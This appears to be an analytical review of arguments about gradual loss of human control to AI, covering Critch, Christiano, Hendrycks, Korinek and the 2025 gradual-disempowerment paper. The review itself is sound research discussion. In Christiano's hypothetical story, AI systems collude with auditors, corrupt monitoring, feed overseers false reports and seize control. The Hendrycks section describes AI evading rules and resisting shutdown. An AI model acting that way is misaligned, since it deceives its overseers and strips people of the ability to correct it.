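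Critch put the chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control over their technology until humans died out at 10 percent or more this century. He put the chance of a single power taking over the world at about 3 percent at most. Shulman thought the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, but probably wouldn't. He believed reasonably good single-single alignment would remove most of the danger.

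Another participant in the thread suggested a way that disaster might happen even if AI were well aligned. Military leaders could delegate to AI systems that were honest and loyal but bad at bargaining. The systems would make rigid threats, sincerely recommend them as the best strategy, and end up in a war that nobody wanted. Shulman replied that AI capable enough for leaders to let it launch nuclear weapons on its own should also be able to forecast that risk.

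The argument about advisers is a strong objection to Critch's ending, in which humanity goes extinct, because almost nobody wants that. It is weaker against a milder ending, since a warning changes what leaders do only if they dislike the outcome, and some of them might welcome a future in which most other people had lost their influence. Critics of Kulveit and colleagues revived the objection in 2025 against an account that does not need everyone to die.

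Critch and Christiano also disagreed about what new researchers should work on. Critch thought large technology companies would try hard anyway to make their systems do what the companies wanted, so a new researcher could do more good by studying how AI-equipped companies and countries might bargain with one another. Christiano thought it was easier to make progress on alignment.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

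Christiano's argument relies on an idea from his *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from an argument in game theory. An extra move never hurts a player in tic-tac-toe, so if the second player had a sure way to win, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no sure way to win.

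Christiano applied this loosely to competition between people and unaligned AI. He assumed that people with similar resources and aligned AI could use a strategy similar to any that an unaligned AI might use to gain influence over the long-run future. If investing everything in factories and computers is the best way to gain influence, people can tell their own AI systems to do that and decide later how to use the influence. People who start with 99 percent of the world's resources should then end up with about 99 percent of the influence.

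If the assumption holds, competition alone can't push people out of the economy. The owners of an aligned company can match anything the rest of the production web does, and their share of the whole stays about the same.

Wei Dai, who has long written about AI risk online, doubted that people could copy strategies this well. He argued that an aligned AI that respects its users' short-term wishes will also respect their mistakes, while an unaligned one can plan far ahead and take advantage of them. Christiano replied that he had in mind wishes such as making money and staying in control of it, which leave the AI free to find a good strategy. But he worried that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, and he thought this was probably one way his assumption could fail.

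The production web is also a problem for the assumption because people can't copy a strategy that uses up the air they breathe. This handicap is small if protecting clean air takes few resources, as Christiano's figures on saving imply. But if a rival can gain a lot by polluting, the handicap is large, and people would need a treaty or an army to protect themselves.

The assumption also protects only people's existing shares of resources. Someone whose only resource is their labor has nothing to invest once machines do the work for less. Christiano asked mostly about shareholders, and he had a good case that aligned companies would look after them. Whether anyone would look after the rest of humanity depends on taxes, charity, and how widely people own shares when the change begins.

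### Christiano's second story

About a week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). He had written it a few months earlier, and Critch's post, which he found similar in many ways, reminded him to share it. In an outer alignment failure, AI systems learn the goal that their training rewarded, but that goal is wrong.

Machine learning takes over factories, construction, investment and weapons design. People are making a lot of money, but they can no longer judge the machines' plans, so they judge the results. In early scandals, a financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, a factory colludes with its auditors, and defending drones in a war game let the enemy take a city while corrupting communications to make the city look safe.

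People fix these problems sensibly. They penalize systems for fraud discovered later, audit the auditors, and add more cameras and satellites. The fixes work, and by every available measure people become healthier, happier and better educated. But the monitoring system soon becomes too complicated for anyone to understand, and its only real goal is to ensure that nobody ever reports a problem. People still train AI watchdogs to warn them of danger, but they can no longer tell real warnings from false ones. The United States can't stop to investigate unless China does too, because a pause would make it militarily irrelevant. In the end the machines seize the sensors and data centers, feed themselves perfect reports forever, and kill or stop anyone who tries to intervene.

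This account improves on Christiano's 2019 explanation of why people don't simply choose better measures. In this version, people repeatedly choose better measures, but the systems learn from each improvement to avoid whatever people could detect. People can add protection only by recognizing a new danger before it shows up in the data, and they do this too slowly to keep up.

Critch's companies stop serving people when they no longer need to appease them. Christiano's story does not involve this kind of dependence. His machines keep producing good results until they gain control of how people measure results, and would presumably do the same if the economy still needed human workers. When readers asked whether the failure lay in the individual machines or in how they interacted, Christiano answered that every machine in the story was misaligned.

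He wrote the story with alignment harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected, and did not offer it as a forecast. He guessed that it lay around the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these scales. The story's world takes about three years to go from "kind of weird" to unrecognizable, which felt a bit fast to him. He thought a slower change would be much less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems.

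Shah thought that Critch and Christiano had told much the same story, with Critch stressing the failure to coordinate and Christiano the failure of alignment. In his view, the story would no longer be very plausible if either failure were much less severe, and Critch agreed. The production web therefore did not explain how people could lose control even if every AI system did what its owner wanted, and Kulveit and colleagues would later need to supply that explanation.

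### How researchers weighed the scenarios

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, 75 of whom replied. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely it was that each of several scenarios had been the cause.

The scenarios were a takeover by a single superintelligent system, each of the two parts of Christiano's 2019 post, a war that AI had made worse, and deliberate misuse. The median estimate for each of these five was between 10 and 12.5 percent, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20 percent.

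Respondents disagreed a lot despite these similar medians. For every scenario, at least one respondent put the probability at 70 percent or more, while 89 percent of respondents gave at least two scenarios a probability of 10 percent or less. Respondents were also not very sure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6 (completely certain).

The survey shows that researchers took slow failure seriously. It described Part I of Christiano's post as a permanent loss of some influence over the future, and respondents gave this about the same weight as sudden takeover, which had received far more attention. The survey can't show whether researchers found Critch's story more convincing than Christiano's, because it came seven months before the production web. Anyone who already had something similar in mind would have had to count it under "other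 scenarios".

Sixty-nine percent of respondents had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since entering the field. Some may have done so only because they came to expect another catastrophe first. Even so, many researchers had begun to shift their attention away from a sudden takeover more than four years before the 2025 paper.

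## 2022–2024: what was added before the 2025 paper

Critch's 2021 story did not explain why companies would harm people if their AI systems did what the owners wanted. Several writers offered partial explanations in 2023 and 2024. Economists had also begun to work out how people could lose their value as workers, in one case before Christiano's first post. By the end of 2024, much of what readers now associate with the 2025 paper had already been published.

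### Why companies would stop serving people

The companies in Critch's production web had flawed objectives because their early management software learned the wrong things. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that AI systems' objectives could get worse over time even if many started out good. Natural selection requires only that the members of a population vary, that later versions resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. Hendrycks thought AI systems would meet these conditions, since companies will use different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever works best for their competitors.

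Hendrycks expected selection to favor "selfish" AI systems, meaning those that spread at the expense of people, whether or not they intend to. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and a rival tells its AI not to get caught, the rival's system has more options, so it will tend to earn more. A system that a company's daily operations depend on will also outlast one that is easy to switch off. He concluded that making some AI systems safe would not be enough, because less scrupulous ones would outcompete them.

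Even a small advantage matters over many generations. If ruthless systems start as 1 percent of the total and spread 5 percent faster per generation than scrupulous ones, they become the majority after about 94 generations, and Hendrycks expected AI generations to be very short. But if ruthless systems lose more to fines, lawsuits and wary customers than they gain by cheating, they die out by the same arithmetic. His main historical evidence was that developers had moved from programs with explicit rules, such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, to neural networks that perform better but are harder to understand. Developers did accept less transparency in return for better performance, but that doesn't mean customers will favor AI that harms them, so the evidence doesn't settle which outcome is more likely.

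The mechanism had precedents. In 2002, Bostrom described hobbyists losing out to more single-minded competitors, and Christiano later compared machine learning to economies and ecosystems in which patterns that expand their own influence can take over. Hendrycks gave a general theory of the mechanism and applied it to the market for AI systems. He also noted that selfish humans still depend on other humans to get what they want, while AI systems might eventually not depend on humans.

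Three months later, Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, applied a similar idea to whole companies. They sorted the ways AI could harm society by who was responsible, and put the production web among those for which no single group is responsible. In their slightly revised version of the story, the companies' objectives are a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status, which the software learned by imitating human executives. In the best ending, people manage to shut the companies down, then endure decades of economic disruption and possibly famine.

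Their analysis matters more for judging what was new in 2025. It reduces the story to four steps: AI spreads while it is useful, competition leads institutions to hand over control gradually, people can't agree on when to slow down, and the automated companies, which can now supply and buy from one another, have "no production- or consumption-driven incentive to protect human well-being".

Critch and Russell don't mention flawed objectives in any of these steps, although the story still includes them, so their analysis is closer to the 2025 argument than Critch's original post was. Critch and Krueger had already written in 2020 about people losing their trade leverage, but Critch and Russell made that loss an explicit step in a causal argument. They did not answer Christiano's question about why a company would turn against its shareholders.

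Critch and Russell also considered the reverse, that people could become dependent on AI, as Clarke had warned in 2020. Some ants that feed on acacia trees similarly lose the ability to digest anything else and end up guarding the trees.

### Why wages could rise and then collapse

The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz had studied the loss of trade leverage before any of the slow-failure accounts appeared. Their 2017 working paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, published as a book chapter in 2018, analyzed "worker-replacing" technology. Earlier machines took over some tasks and left others that only people could do, but a machine that is a perfect substitute for a worker leaves that worker no other tasks to move on to.

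Since manufacturers can keep building such machines, the long-run gains go to the owners of whatever remains scarce, such as land. Korinek and Stiglitz argued that a government could tax landowners and compensate workers without shrinking the economy, because landowners can't respond to a tax by producing less land. Whether a government would do so was a political question, which they called beyond the scope of their paper.

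They were less hopeful about a future in which people did not own the AI systems or could not enforce their ownership. At first, these systems would mostly want things of little interest to people, such as silicon, and trade with them would make people richer. As the systems multiplied, they would compete for land and energy and push up the prices of both, and people's incomes would eventually fall behind. The population could then shrink without anyone starving, if people decided they couldn't afford children.

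Christiano's 2019 account does not include this mechanism. At the end of the production web, machines use up or ruin what people need, whereas here they outbid people for it, and every sale could be legal and voluntary. Korinek and Stiglitz suggested forbidding people to sell their land and energy rights to AI systems, which would probably offer tempting prices. The ban would create a kind of human "reservation", but it would work only if people could enforce it. Korinek and Stiglitz doubted that people could enforce property rights against much more intelligent systems, any more than a two-year-old could against adults.

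Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, modeled what happens to wages on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as AI that can perform every task humans can. In their model, wages can rise for a long time and then collapse while some tasks still require people:

1. Producing anything takes many different tasks, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another.
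2. Machines take over the simplest tasks, and workers move to the rest. The tasks that still need people now limit how much the economy can produce, so an extra worker is very valuable and wages rise.
3. Machines take over more tasks, and workers crowd into the few that remain. An extra worker adds less and less, so wages start to fall.
4. Eventually each remaining task has as much labor as each automated task has machinery. Workers are then no scarcer than machines, and a worker earns only what a machine doing the same work would earn.

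If K is the amount of machinery and L the amount of labor, measured by the work they can do, the last step occurs when the automated share of tasks reaches K / (K + L). In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, there is ten times as much machinery as labor, so this happens at 10/11, or about 91 percent. With an automated share of a, output in that example is

Y = [a⁵ / 10⁴ + (1 − a)⁵]^(−1/4),

and the wage is [Y × (1 − a)]⁵. These formulas give the following values, with output and wages both equal to 1 before any automation.

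| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 70% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 99% |
| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 | 78% |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 | 43% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages rise almost the whole time until machines do more than four-fifths of the tasks, then fall by about 85 percent while machines take over only another 8 percent of tasks. Someone watching wages alone would therefore see almost no sign of the coming fall.

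The example holds the amount of machinery fixed. In reality, automation makes machinery more profitable, so people invest in more of it, which makes labor relatively scarce again. With a hundred times as much machinery as labor, the threshold moves from 91 to 99 percent. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment, though under full automation no amount of investment prevents their collapse. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarizes the model, notes that wages may decline even if full automation never arrives.

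Korinek and Suh simulated four futures. If some tasks are always too complex for machines and automation proceeds steadily, wages rise forever. If machines can do everything within 20 years, or within five, the economy grows far faster than before, but wages collapse as full automation approaches. In the fourth, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but they recover once investment catches up. They also found that wages could keep growing if society reserved enough jobs, such as priest and judge, for people.

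Neither Christiano nor Critch had anything like this wage path, and Kulveit and colleagues based a diagram on it. But the wage path doesn't show that humanity loses power, because Korinek and Suh's model has a single representative household that supplies all the labor and owns all the machinery. In the example above, that household is still 11 times richer after wages collapse than it was before automation. In a real economy, the collapse would mainly hurt people who own little besides their labor, the same people whom Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption doesn't protect.

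### Why people might not stop it

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (October 2024), Critch estimated an 85 percent chance that humanity would not survive the development of AI. He attributed 35 percentage points to humans losing control of one of the first AGI systems. He attributed the other 50 to what he called industrial dehumanization, in which people keep control at first but gradually cede the Earth to an economy that can run without them. He placed 40 of those 50 points between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. In 2021, he had put the chance of a similar gradual extinction by the end of the century at 10 percent or more.

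The production web could already lead to industrial dehumanization, and Critch added an explanation of why people would allow it. He expected between 1 and 10 percent of humans to accept machines as humanity's successors, an attitude he called successionism, and to gain power by helping the machine economy grow. This could happen even if their AI systems obeyed them perfectly. It is an answer to Christiano's question about shareholders, because some of them would not object to the outcome.

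Critch did not derive the 50 percent from a model. His evidence for successionism came from conversations with hundreds of colleagues. From these he estimated that more than 1 percent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 percent, felt comfortable with human extinction if it served other goals. AI developers may not be typical of the people who own companies or run governments.

His dates also require successionists to gain power quickly. If they started with 5 percent of the world's wealth and needed half of it within ten years, the ratio of their wealth to everyone else's would have to rise by about 34 percent a year. They might need much less than half if they only had to build and protect a self-sufficient economy. But the other 90 to 99 percent of people would have strong reasons to stop them. One commenter on Critch's post thought, as Shulman had in 2021, that AI advice could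 help those people do so.

Critch proposed strengthening industries that serve people rather than machines, such as healthcare, farming and education, so that they would lobby for human interests. He had started a healthcare company partly for this reason. Another commenter asked how people could keep such industries going without any economic, political or military power. Critch replied that they couldn't, and that they would have to keep some power over machines to survive.

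People might also want to respond but no longer be able to. This possibility is central to the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, posted in January 2024 and later revised. The paper distinguished "decisive" risks, in which one abrupt event destroys humanity or its prospects, from "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until an event that it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

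In her example, set in 2040, several problems each make the others harder to handle. Fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids, while small laboratories use AI to design more dangerous pathogens. Governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025.

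Christiano's correlated automation failure also involved a shock to a fragile society, but influence-seeking AI systems turned the shock into a catastrophe. In Kasirzadeh's account, criminals, governments and ordinary malfunctions could do enough damage without such systems. This extends the older mechanism to many more causes. It also connects extinction risk to harms such as surveillance and discrimination, which other researchers had usually studied separately from it.

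Kasirzadeh's account relies on harm accumulating faster than society can repair it. *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that her scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse, and no organized opposition. She allowed for partial recoveries but expected society to become more fragile overall. Society could instead become less fragile if, for example, a city that lost power for a week spent the next year making its grid more secure.

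An accumulative catastrophe also ends differently from gradual disempowerment. Institutions break down in Kasirzadeh's account, but Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that might keep running smoothly without serving people.

### What was still missing at the end of 2024

- These works did not explain in any detail why a government would keep serving citizens whose labor, taxes and military service it no longer needed. The closest precedent that Kulveit and colleagues cite is a 2024 paper by MacInnes and colleagues, who argued that competition between states strongly affects how well states treat people.
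- Hendrycks had described ideologies that spread even though they harm the people who hold them, but those ideologies still needed human believers. The works above did not develop an account of what would happen to culture if ideas could spread among machines.
- Kasirzadeh had described harms spreading between the economy, politics and the military. There was still no general argument for why using one institution to repair another might fail.
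- The case rested on stories, models and analogies. Nobody had offered a measure of how much influence people in general were losing to AI.

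## 2025: the claim that institutions serve people because they need them

The earlier accounts mostly didn't explain why governments and companies look after people. Kulveit and colleagues argued in January 2025 that they do so largely because they need people. Their paper appeared again in July at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Between those dates, Drago and Laine (2025) gave much the same explanation in *The Intelligence Curse*, drawing on the politics of oil-rich countries. The two works aren't fully independent, since Drago and Laine thank David Duvenaud, a co-author of the January paper, for reviewing early drafts.

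Kulveit and colleagues make six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate choices, such as voting, and partly because the systems can't run without human labor and thought.
3. If the systems come to need less human labor and thought, people lose influence of both kinds, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
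4. The systems already reward some behavior that harms people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they fail together, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps the ability to stay alive.

Christiano had already argued in 2019 that AI would make society better at pursuing the wrong goals. The 2025 paper differs by arguing that institutions serve people because they depend on people.

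### Explicit and implicit alignment

Kulveit and colleagues call the deliberate steering of institutions explicit alignment. People do it when they vote, strike, boycott a company, give to charity or turn down a job in an industry they dislike. Implicit alignment is the tendency of institutions to serve people because the institutions depend on them. In the paper's example, farmers, shippers and baristas supply a cup of coffee mostly because they want to be paid, and they don't have to care whether coffee drinkers are happy. Customers can pay them because customers also do useful work.

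Explicit alignment gets much of its force from implicit alignment. When bus drivers strike, the city has to negotiate because the buses don't run without them. If the buses drive themselves, the drivers keep their legal right to strike, but a strike no longer stops the buses. Elections work in a similar way. A president who loses and refuses to leave may face a general strike, unpaid taxes and soldiers who go home. A government that could do without workers, taxpayers and soldiers would have less to fear from ignoring the result, even if the constitution hadn't changed.

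Kulveit and colleagues think that people underrate implicit alignment because nobody has ever seen a society without it. That is plausible, but the lack of such a society also makes the claim hard to test. And dependence has never guaranteed decent treatment. They acknowledge that institutions have produced horrors while still relying on people, but argue that this reliance at least limited how bad things could get, since a system that failed to meet basic human needs would eventually collapse. That collapse can take a long time. Slavery in the Americas lasted more than three centuries, even though slaveholders depended on the people they enslaved for nearly everything.

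### The economy

Kulveit and colleagues begin by noting that in the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and payments for labor have made up about 60 percent for over a century. These figures suggest that people largely decide what the economy produces because they buy most of it, and that they can afford to buy it because they are paid for their work. If AI does the work instead, most of the money no longer goes to workers, and companies have less reason to make what workers want.

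Consumer spending doesn't have to fall with wages, because people can also spend dividends. The labor share could fall to zero while consumers still bought 70 percent of output, provided that people owned the machines and spent the profits. Whether they would keep that ownership became one of the main disputes about the paper.

The most familiar reason for companies to replace people with AI is competitive pressure, which Critch had described in 2021. Companies can also copy an AI system as soon as they have the computers to run it, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must also provide minimum wages, safe workplaces and payroll contributions for human workers, and they have almost no comparable obligations for machines.

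The paper's most interesting addition is anticipatory disinvestment, which starts before AI can do the work well enough. A student who expects AI to read X-rays in ten years has little reason to spend those years learning to read them, and a hospital that expects the same stops paying for the training. Ten years later, the hospital is short of radiologists and has to buy the software, perhaps even if the software is worse than everyone expected. Clarke warned in 2020 that society might close the schools that taught people to do the work themselves, but in that account people were already relying on AI rather than just expecting to.

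Drago and Laine describe a similar process inside companies. They expect firms to stop hiring juniors first, because a hiring freeze causes less trouble than a layoff. Better AI systems would then take over the work of each higher layer, often when a recession gives managers an excuse. Eventually only the top executives would be left, and a few firms would replace them too. Drago and Laine call this last stage their most speculative.

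The milder result would be relative disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces 100 and consumers spend 70 of it. If the economy then grows a hundredfold while consumer spending triples, people are better off, but their spending falls from 70 percent of output to about 2 percent (210 out of 10,000), and most economic activity has nothing to do with them.

The disempowerment becomes absolute if necessities grow too expensive. In the same example, if the price of land rises a hundredfold along with the economy, a family with three times its old income can buy only 3 percent as much land as before. Korinek and Stiglitz had already described people losing a bidding war with machines for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies might stop making goods for humans because other customers are more profitable, but it is harder to see how this would happen without a bidding war. A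 bakery next to a data center with a hundred times its sales would close if the data center bid up the rent, but not merely because the data center sold more.

### The state

The same reasoning applies to governments, which Critch had treated mainly as regulators that couldn't keep up. Kulveit and colleagues look at what governments get from their citizens, beginning with tax. A government that depends on taxes from people's work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and free enough to be productive. If most of its revenue comes from AI companies, it has more reason to look after data centers.

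Governments also need people to police the streets and fight wars. They can't treat their soldiers, or the population the soldiers come from, too badly, because an angry army can overthrow a government or stand aside while someone else does. Individual officers can refuse an order. AI could remove both restraints and find the organizers of a protest before it begins.

This gives rulers a motive for automation that companies lack. A company replaces a worker when a machine is cheaper or better, but a ruler might replace the police with machines that cost more and work slightly worse. Machines that function as intended don't gain power of their own or object on moral grounds.

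The third part of the argument is about law, where officials and judges now use discretion to soften rigid rules. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is, until ordinary people can't deal with the legal system without an AI system of their own. But in this scenario people lose their understanding of an institution more than their leverage over it, and Christiano's 2019 account already described much of that loss.

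Duvenaud went further in an August 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin. He argued that governments let people move around freely partly because people have to get to work, and that governments can tolerate protest because most protesters have jobs to go back to. He thought that if 30 or 40 percent of people had nothing but free time, a state that still allowed today's level of civil disobedience would collapse, so whichever party was in power would have to restrict it. Wiblin pointed out the tension that people would lose political power because they had become better at making trouble, and Duvenaud accepted that description. Rich countries already have many pensioners with free time, and they have not brought down the state, but a pensioner with a secure income has less to protest about than someone who has just lost a career.

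Duvenaud also expected people who live on government payments to become less tolerant of one another. If the total is fixed, every extra dollar for one group comes out of another's share, so each group has a reason to want the others to speak less persuasively. He conceded that the groups might campaign together for a larger total.

### A ruler's arithmetic

An invented example shows which parts of this argument matter most. The people of a country produce 100 a year, and a ruler who cares nothing for them takes 30 percent in tax. Schools, clinics and honest courts cost 10, which leaves the ruler with 20. If the ruler closed them all and governed by force, people would produce half as much, and tax revenue would fall from 30 to 15. The ruler would save 10 but lose 15, and so keeps them open.

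Now suppose AI systems bring the ruler 200 a year and people produce only 20. Repression still halves what people produce, but that costs the ruler only 3. Public services still cost 10, so the ruler gains 7 by closing the schools.

In general, serving people pays as long as

tax rate × share of output lost to repression × people's output > cost of services.

With these numbers, people stop being worth the expense to the ruler once their output falls below about 67, which is still about two-thirds of its old level.

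| Situation | Ruler's income after serving people | Ruler's income after repressing them |
|---|---|---|
| People produce 100 | 20 | 15 |
| People produce 100, and oil brings in 100 | 120 | 115 |
| People produce 20, and AI brings in 200 | 196 | 203 |

The row about oil shows that oil money alone doesn't make repression profitable, because the ruler still loses the same 15 in tax. But a ruler with oil gives up only about 4 percent of the available income to rule by force, compared with a quarter for a ruler without oil, and may think having no opposition is worth it. AI could go further and make repression profitable, because it also reduces what people produce.

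The formula also helps explain slavery and serfdom. If repression destroys only a fifth of people's output, perhaps because an overseer can easily watch their field work, then even when they produce 100, repression costs the ruler 6, less than the 10 that services cost. Being needed protects people only if they work much better when free and educated. Drago and Laine cite the historian Ian Morris, who argues that farming societies almost all became rigid hierarchies, while industrial states had reason to want educated workers and wealthy consumers.

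The ruler with AI might not close the schools, for two reasons. Keeping them open costs about 3 percent of a very large income, so even slight goodwill, or a slight wish to be remembered well, could be reason enough to do it. The table also leaves out revolution. If repression brought even a 4 percent chance each year of losing everything, the ruler would do better to pay for the schools, and a richer ruler has more to lose. The claim therefore depends heavily on the argument about security forces, because lost tax revenue gives the ruler a reason to neglect people only if they can't fight back.

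### What oil states show

Countries that live on oil are the nearest thing to a test of this claim. Political scientists call them rentier states because their governments live on income from a resource instead of taxes on their people's work. Kulveit and colleagues use them as an illustration, while Drago and Laine build their whole account on them and name it after the "resource curse", the idea that natural wealth tends to leave a country worse governed and its people poorer.

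Ross (2014), in *What have we learned about the resource curse?*, reviewed a literature of hundreds of studies and found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer, increases certain kinds of corruption and helps set off violent conflict in poorer countries. The first finding fits the 2025 argument well, although it concerns how long authoritarian governments last, not whether democracies become authoritarian.

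Other researchers doubted that oil was to blame. Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, compared each country with itself over time and found that dependence on oil and minerals did not undermine democracy. Conflict and bad institutions may instead make countries dependent on resources, as Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte argue in work described in *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010), a post from New York University's Development Research Institute. If a civil war drives out every business except the oil wells, the country becomes dependent on oil, and oil will appear to have caused the damage.

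In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross reexamined Haber and Menaldo's data, which went back to 1800. They accepted that there might have been no curse before the 1970s but found a pronounced one from about 1980. Their explanation is that foreign companies took most of the profits until governments in developing countries began to capture them during the 1970s.

If they are right, this is better support for the 2025 mechanism than a simple correlation would be, because the harm appears when the money reaches the government. It also means that AI would free a government from depending on its taxpayers only if the government could collect AI's profits. If people lost their jobs to software owned by a foreign company that their government couldn't tax, the government would be short of money, unlike a rentier state, and might depend more than ever on whatever its people could still produce.

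Existing institutions matter too. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly strong democracies did not. Norway, the usual example, already had a capable and mostly honest civil service when it found oil. Its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person.

Norway also fits poorly with the warning sign that Drago and Laine propose. They write that corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, and minerals supply about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They argue that the intelligence curse is taking hold when other countries' revenues start to look like these. But Norway and Congo have similar figures, even though Norway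 is among the best places in the world to live and Congo is among the poorest.

Dictatorships also differ in how well they serve their people. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and in each, one autocrat had held power since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's did.

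Oil had made both populations less useful to their rulers, but only one ruler had enough reason to fear a revolt. This supports the conclusion from the arithmetic above that such fear can protect people who bring in little revenue. Drago and Laine reply that a frightened ruler can go back to repression once the danger passes, and that AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could remove the danger for good. Oil never removed it, because even the richest oil state needs human soldiers, clerks and drillers, and will run out of oil one day. The evidence from oil may understate what AI could do, but nobody has observed a government that needed neither its people's money nor their obedience.

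### War, taxes and rights

The other historical support comes from research on how states formed. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that European states became more inclusive because they relied on their people for money and soldiers. They also cite the political scientist Margaret Levi, who argued that governments can collect taxes only if most people pay more or less willingly. Their other examples are South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments invested in education and the countries became democracies about two generations later.

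Drago and Laine go back much further, with an example from the 2024 paper by MacInnes and colleagues on competition between states. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could afford bronze weapons and chariots, and this elite dominated the battlefield. Iron was common enough to arm whole armies of foot soldiers. Power then spread more widely, and economic inequality fell. On this account, people gained influence when armies needed more of them, and could lose it if that need ended.

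The historical record doesn't always fit this claim. The Soviet Union depended on its people's labor and military service as much as almost any state in history. It taught them to read and built clinics for them, but it also sent millions of them to labor camps. Being needed seems to secure schooling and medical care more reliably than political rights. Even the schooling may have had another cause. Kulveit and colleagues cite an article by Agustina Paglayan to support their claim about public education, but she traces the origins of state schooling largely to rulers' wish for obedient subjects and their fear of violent unrest, which means these rulers, like Oman's, were responding to a threat.

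### Who ends up with power

Drago and Laine describe the same mechanism as Kulveit and colleagues but disagree about who is likely to benefit. They expect power to go to the people and organizations that control AI and whatever AI needs, such as land, energy and chips. These would probably remain under human control, "at least for a while". Most people would therefore lose their influence to a few others. Kulveit and colleagues say that the existing debate often focuses on this concentration of power, and they want readers to consider that a great deal of power could instead effectively pass to AI systems, at the expense of humans in general.

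Drago and Laine give another reason why the people on top would stay there. Rich investors currently depend on talented outsiders, who are hard to find, hard to judge and often too attached to their own ideas to be bought. A company that had copied a brilliant AI researcher ten thousand times would not have these problems. Investors could then buy results directly, and someone who started with only ability would have nothing to sell. Even in Drago and Laine's best case, a kind of richer and more unequal Norway, a family might owe its position to an uncle who once worked at OpenAI. Neither Christiano nor Critch had said much about social mobility, so this argument adds to their accounts, although it concerns which humans hold power, not whether humans hold it.

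The disagreement affects what people should do. Drago and Laine want to spread AI widely, build systems that help workers instead of replacing them, and strengthen democracy. Giving everyone a capable AI system is a sensible response to the threat of a small group controlling all of them, but it does less about competition that pushes everyone to hand over more decisions, and could intensify that competition by adding competitors. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people have lost, limiting what AI systems may own or decide, and improving democratic institutions, but they write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

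The invented ruler fits Drago and Laine's version better, because at the end of the example the people are helpless and the ruler is richer than ever. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity as a whole loses power, so they also have to explain why the ruler would lose it too. They argue, mostly as the 2019 and 2021 accounts did, that AI systems will act too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee, and that leaders who insist on deciding things themselves will lose to leaders who don't.

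### Bad measures and lost leverage

A perfect measure of public safety would solve much of the problem with Christiano's police. But the ruler in the example above could know exactly how much every citizen was suffering, and have perfectly obedient AI systems, and would still save 7 by closing the schools. The example also includes no rival company or country, so ending competition wouldn't change the result once AI was doing most of the work. By these tests, the loss of leverage is a separate mechanism from Christiano's bad measures and from the competition that drives Critch's story.

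Earlier work had already made this claim. In one line of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the companies of the production web have "no further need" to appease humans, and Critch had made the same point in work with Krueger and with Russell. For companies, the 2025 paper mainly explained why this happens. For governments, it went well beyond the 2019 and 2021 posts, but political scientists had been making similar arguments about oil, taxes and armies for decades. Kulveit and colleagues' contribution was to see that institutions' dependence on people was common to all these cases, and that AI might end it in all of them at about the same time.

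## 2025: culture, and failures that spread between institutions

Kulveit and colleagues made a related argument about culture, meaning the beliefs, customs, stories and tastes that people learn from one another. This argument is about which ideas spread, rather than what a ruler or a company gains by neglecting people, because nobody is in charge of a culture. They also argued that the economy, culture and the state affect one another, so people who lost influence over one would find it harder to keep influence over the others.

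### Ideas that no longer need people

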